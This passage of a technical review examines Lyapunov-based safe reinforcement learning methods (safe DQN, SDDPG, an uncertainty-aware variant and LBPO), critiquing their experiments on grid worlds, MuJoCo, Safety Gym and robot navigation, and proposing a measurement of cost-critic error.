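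In the learning experiments, Chow and colleagues compared safe DQN and safe DPI with their unconstrained counterparts and with Lagrangian versions, whose multiplier they chose by an extensive grid search. The agent saw either a code for its position or an image of the map, and the cost limit was 1 or 5, giving four settings with 20 runs each. Both safe algorithms solved the task, in some cases with returns close to those of the unconstrained agents. Once either found a safe policy, all its later policies were also safe. The Lagrangian agents often had lower returns and were more likely to exceed the limit.

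That is the best result in favour of the method, especially given the randomised starting policy. However, the curves are averaged over runs, which can hide a run that broke the limit. If 19 runs had a cost of 0.7 and one had a cost of 2.7, the average would be 0.8, below a limit of 1. The result also applies only "once an algorithm had found a safe policy", so it excludes the period before that. In *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021) reran safe DQN as a comparison for their own method, on a similar grid with the same network sizes and training schedule, and it reached a safe policy only at the end of training. The two findings are compatible, but together they suggest that the safe period can start very late.

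Comparing the planning and learning results does not isolate the critic's effect either, because the learning runs also had a different starting policy, shorter episodes, and a policy network that copies the linear programme's solutions.

### Simulated locomotion

In 2019, Chow and colleagues moved to continuous actions, running each method ten times on each of four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

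| Task | What adds 1 to the constraint cost | Steps per episode | Limit with DDPG | Limit with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | A step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | A step outside a strip 5 units wide | 65 | 7 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Collecting one of 8 bombs | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Ant-Gather | Collecting one of 8 bombs | Up to 500 | 10 | 5 |

The Lyapunov methods quickly brought the constraint cost below the limit and kept it there, while the unconstrained agents broke the limit and the Lagrangian agents fluctuated around it. Across four tasks and two base algorithms, the Lyapunov agents were safer than the Lagrangian agents in four of eight comparisons. In three of these, all with PPO, the Lagrangian agent broke the limit during training and the Lyapunov agents did not. In the fourth, Point-Circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian agent exceeded the limit more often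 but earned a much higher return. On Point-Circle with PPO, the methods performed similarly. In the other three comparisons, all with DDPG, the Lyapunov agents' advantage was a higher return.

The DDPG limit of 10 in Ant-Gather may not have restricted anything. Each episode begins with eight bombs, so no agent can reach the limit if each bomb counts once.

On both gathering tasks, the DDPG agents also had twice the cost limit of the PPO agents, which could satisfy lower limits. Chow and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between replayed data and the current policy, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Other differences between DDPG and PPO could matter too, such as how they fit the critic and how far they let the policy move in one update. Running SDDPG with replay buffers of different sizes would have helped test the explanation.

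Correcting each action (a-projection) often led to faster learning and fewer violations than constraining the policy's weights (θ-projection). Chow and colleagues attribute this to a-projection's smoother and less conservative updates. Another possible reason is that θ-projection averages the constraint over states.

### Navigation, where every method ended above the limit

The last task in the 2019 paper is the closest to a real application. A wheeled robot with a noisy laser scanner has to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away that it can't see at the start. The constraint cost measures the robot's speed during collisions, so it can brush against a wall but not ram it. Episodes last 100 steps, costs are not discounted, and the limit is 100. Chow and colleagues trained each DDPG-based method 50 times.

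All the methods settled at an average cost above the limit. The Lyapunov methods still had the highest success rates, where success means getting to the goal before the collision cost reaches the limit. A method can succeed on most trips and still exceed the limit on average, because the worst trips raise the average so much. For example, if 80 per cent of trips cost 20 and the rest cost 600, the average is 136.

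Chow and colleagues partly blame the strict limit for the violation, but this explanation only works if the robot could not learn any policy that meets the limit. They could have checked this by training a policy only to minimise the constraint cost. The size of the overrun is also hard to interpret, because the printed cost formula divides the collision speed by the 100 steps of the episode, so a robot would need to average 100 metres per second in collisions to reach the limit. The plotted costs must therefore use a different scale.

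In a larger simulated building, with goals up to 15 metres away, success rates fell for every method. The Lyapunov agents did better than the others as the distance grew, and their collision costs stayed lower. Chow and colleagues then ran one of the a-projection policies on a real Fetch robot, which drove 500 metres through an office, repeating 12 trips five times. It avoided furniture and people, but it wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. They report no collision costs for the drive. Even if all 60 trips were collision-free, the true collision rate could be nearly 5 per cent per trip (at 95 per cent confidence).

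### How the reported settings were chosen

Chow and colleagues chose the settings for the MuJoCo results, including whether to use the safeguard, partly by how well they satisfied the constraint. They did this for every method, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but every method looks safer than it would on a user's first attempt.

Searching over many settings can produce a sizeable drop in measured cost by chance alone. The search covered at least five settings, and five settings with two options each give 32 combinations. If all 32 were equally good and their measured average costs varied with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest would be about 10 below the true average, which is a fifth of the half-cheetah's limit. The rejected combinations also had to be run, and on a physical robot their collisions would count.

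A cost curve can't separate the critic's error from other causes of excess cost. The cost may stay below the limit even with an inaccurate critic if the policy left much of its cost budget unused, and it may exceed the limit because of the linear approximations alone.

### Lowering the limit

The simplest correction Chow and colleagues propose is to enforce d0(1 − δ) instead of d0, with δ between 0 and 1. They don't suggest a value for δ, and they didn't include it among the settings they searched, so their results don't show how well the correction works.

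The ten-step delivery robot shows how large δ would have to be. If the critic's estimate of the cost difference between fast and slow is a fraction ρ of the true difference, the smallest margin that keeps the next policy feasible is

δ = 1 − [D̂_B(x0) + ρ (d0 − D_B(x0))] / d0

This assumes the policy uses its whole budget. The last column of the table shows what is lost by adding the margin when the critic is exact and no margin is needed.

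| Error in the critic | Margin needed | Share of fast steps with this margin and an exact critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.6% |
| All values 0.14 too low | 14% | 23.6% |
| Only the fast action, 0.14 too low | 40% | 14.3% |
| Only the fast action, 0.20 too low | 57% | 8.2% |
| Baseline's cost is 1.5 but the estimate is 0.9 | 60% | 7.1% |

A margin of 10 or 20 per cent, which most engineers would find natural, covers only the mildest of these errors. The 40 per cent margin keeps working over repeated updates if the robot measures its current total cost correctly. If the estimated cost differences are always half their true size, the cost per trip alternates between 0.2 and 1.0 with the margin, compared with 0.2 and 1.8 without it.

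A margin set as a fraction of the limit also doesn't depend on the size of the critic's error. With δ = 0.2, a limit of 5 obstacle hits leaves a margin of one hit, which over 100 steps covers an average residual of −0.01. With a limit of 1, the same δ covers only −0.002, although there is no reason to expect the critic to be five times more accurate.

### Choosing exploratory actions by predicted risk

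Jeddi and colleagues wanted to remove the need for a feasible starting policy and to handle situations that the agent hasn't seen before. They combine safe DQN with a Transformer, a network that here serves as a memory of the episode so far. A group of smaller networks uses this memory to predict the probability P that a sequence of actions will break the constraint. Each network trains on a different resampling of the data, and randomly switching off some of its units gives further variation. The spread of the predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. The agent then takes the actions that minimise

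λ_e × (average of P) + λ_v × (standard deviation of P)

The uncertainty affects only which actions the agent tries. The formula for ε̂, the target for the cost critic and the Lyapunov constraint are the same as in safe DQN. If the cost critic underestimates an action's cost, the constraint is as loose as in safe DQN. The method may still help indirectly, because different exploration changes the data in the replay buffer.

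Jeddi and colleagues set the weight for the uncertainty term, λ_v, to −2,000. The agent minimises the quantity containing this term, so a negative weight favours actions with uncertain predictions, which is the opposite of risk aversion. Either the sign or the formula is presumably a misprint.

The experiments compared the new method with safe DQN and two Lagrangian algorithms. One set used grids with fixed obstacles and cost limits of 1 and 5. The other used a 16-by-16 grid with eight moving obstacles and a cost limit of 10, where the agent saw only a 5-by-8 window of cells. With fixed obstacles, the new method had the lowest constraint cost at every obstacle density and higher returns than safe DQN on the densest grids. It kept to the limit from the first episodes onwards, while safe DQN did so only at the end of training. With moving obstacles, safe DQN also became safe only at the end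 of training, and the Lagrangian agents never did.

These results appear as curves, with no count of violations. The early safety is hard to explain, because an untrained predictor can't identify obstacles. The method also changes the network, the memory and the exploration rule at once, and no experiment separates their effects. Jeddi and colleagues attribute the higher returns mainly to the memory.

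### A barrier in place of a projection

Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization (LBPO), by Sikchi and colleagues, replaces the projection with the logarithmic barrier −β log(ε − rise). Each update uses only the barrier's slope at the current policy, so the barrier acts as a penalty on the estimated cost with weight β/ε. The update resembles a Lagrangian method whose multiplier grows as the unused budget shrinks. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.025 when the unused budget is 20, 0.5 when it is 1 and 5 when it is 0.1.

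This makes LBPO less sensitive to one kind of critic error. If the critic halves every difference in cost, a projection allows twice the intended increase and can overshoot the limit. In LBPO, the same error halves the penalty at first, so the policy's cost rises further. But LBPO estimates the budget ε from fresh episodes, so as the true cost rises, ε shrinks and the penalty weight β/ε grows. With small steps, the policy settles below the limit, with half the spare budget it would have had with an accurate critic. This protection fails if the critic ranks the actions wrongly, because the penalty then pushes the policy towards higher-cost actions.

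The tests used Safety Gym, a set of 12 simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals or pushes a box to them among hazards. The tasks combine three robots, two assignments and two levels of difficulty. The cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, and each method had three runs. All the safe methods started from the same initial policy. Besides CPO, a Lagrangian form of PPO and their own version of SDDPG, Sikchi and colleagues included a deliberately crude method, BACKTRACK, which maximises reward while the policy is safe and minimises cost while it isn't.

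The table gives the percentage of policies during training that exceeded the limit. It leaves out the four tasks with the four-legged Doggo robot, which none of the safe methods learned. CPO, SDDPG and LBPO never exceeded the limit on those tasks, but they also earned almost no reward.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SDDPG | BACKTRACK | LBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 48 | 79 | 78 | 85 | 4 |
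| PointGoal2 | 60 | 75 | 98 | 94 | 34 |
| PointPush1 | 51 | 14 | 12 | 19 | 0 |
| PointPush2 | 51 | 66 | 36 | 77 | 0 |
| CarGoal1 | 56 | 89 | 54 | 79 | 3 |
| CarGoal2 | 61 | 57 | 68 | 84 | 0 |
| CarPush1 | 39 | 10 | 26 | 23 | 1 |
| CarPush2 | 58 | 49 | 23 | 79 | 3 |
| Average | 53 | 55 | 49 | 68 | 6 |
| Average return, as a percentage of unconstrained PPO's | 47 | 21 | 30 | 45 | 38 |

About half of SDDPG's policies broke the limit, a much higher share than you would expect from the 2019 curves. Only 6 per cent of LBPO's policies did, and LBPO also earned more reward than SDDPG on average. LBPO's worst result was on PointGoal2, where even training on the constraint cost alone had not produced a safe starting policy.

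The percentages don't show how far the policies exceeded the limit. A method that aims for exactly 25 will land slightly above it in about half its updates through noise alone, and those updates count as unsafe. LBPO aims lower by design. Sikchi and colleagues didn't compare it with SDDPG under a lowered limit, which would settle how much the barrier itself contributes. They also chose β from four values for the best balance of cost and reward on these same tasks.

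The figures only partly support their view that CPO and SDDPG are safe because of backtracking. BACKTRACK exceeded the limit more often than SDDPG on six of the eight tasks, so SDDPG's constraint seems to have prevented some violations. But BACKTRACK also earned 50% more reward than SDDPG, and policies that attempt less usually incur less cost, which may explain part of the difference in violations.

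Some details of the implementation are unclear. The budget formula uses discounted cost, but the plots show undiscounted cost against the limit of 25. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps is only about 2.5 after discounting, so a budget computed from the formula as written would appear almost unused when the plotted cost reached the limit. Sikchi and colleagues also write that they ignore the barrier when β is below a threshold of 0.05, but every β they used is below that. The threshold may instead apply to the weight β/ε. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the barrier would then switch on once the unused budget fell below 10.

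A smaller experiment comes closest to testing the effect of critic error. An agent starts at the centre of a plane and takes ten steps of limited length, with some random drift. Its distance from the centre counts as both reward and constraint cost, so the two conflict completely. The limit is 2, and an agent that always moved outwards would have a cost of about 13. Sikchi and colleagues varied the number of samples used to fit the cost critic and counted violations across 100 rounds of training, averaged over five runs. With fewer samples, violations rose quickly for CPO and SDDPG and much less for LBPO.

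This supports the argument about the shrinking budget, but the experiment varied the amount of data without measuring the resulting error. LBPO's published procedure also uses the same episodes to estimate the total cost. If the experiment did the same, fewer samples made both the budget and the comparisons between actions less accurate, and we can't separate the two effects using the violation counts.

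### The missing measurement

Few later papers build on this construction. Kushwaha and Biron's review of Lyapunov and barrier methods, revised in 2026, has a category for methods that use a Lyapunov function to define the feasible policies of a CMDP, and it contains only the 2018 and 2019 papers by Chow and colleagues. The review lists the validity of learned certificates under function approximation and distribution shift as an open problem. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) tests a rival method on grid worlds and MuJoCo tasks like those of Chow and colleagues. Its constraint adds the expected cost so far to the expected cost still to come, so it needs two learned cost values instead of one. The paper's feasibility theorem assumes both values are exact. In the standard grid world, the theorem also requires each update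 to move at most 1/16,000 of the probability at any state, even from a policy that never hits an obstacle.

No 2025 or 2026 paper on a Lyapunov-constrained method seems to report the cost critic's error alongside the true cost of the method's policies, though such a figure could easily have been missed in an appendix. Gao and colleagues measured only average gaps, and only for CPO and a Lagrangian method. For a Lyapunov method, how the error differs between actions also matters.

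The measurement that would answer the question is cheap. Before each update, save the critic, the baseline and ε̂. Then run the new policy and, in each episode, calculate two sums over the steps:

- policy part: Σ [Q̂_L(x_t,a_t) − L̂(x_t) − ε̂]
- critic part: Σ [d(x_t) + ε̂ + L̂(x_{t+1}) − Q̂_L(x_t,a_t)]

All the estimates cancel except the one at the start, which equals d0, so the two sums add up to the episode's constraint cost minus d0. (If a time limit cuts the episode short, the estimate at the last state also remains.) Averaged over episodes, the first sum is the amount by which the policy missed its constraint, and the second is the critic's residuals with their sign reversed. In the ten-step example with the fast action underestimated by 0.14, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.8. LBPO already runs 30 episodes with each new policy, so calculating both sums would require no extra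 simulation.

The grid world would also allow a controlled experiment. For any fixed baseline, solving 625 linear equations gives the exact cost values of the grid's 625 cells. Safe DQN could run once with its learned critic and once with these exact values, with the same starting policy, exploration and distillation. The difference in true constraint cost, averaged over enough pairs of runs, would be the effect of the critic's error.
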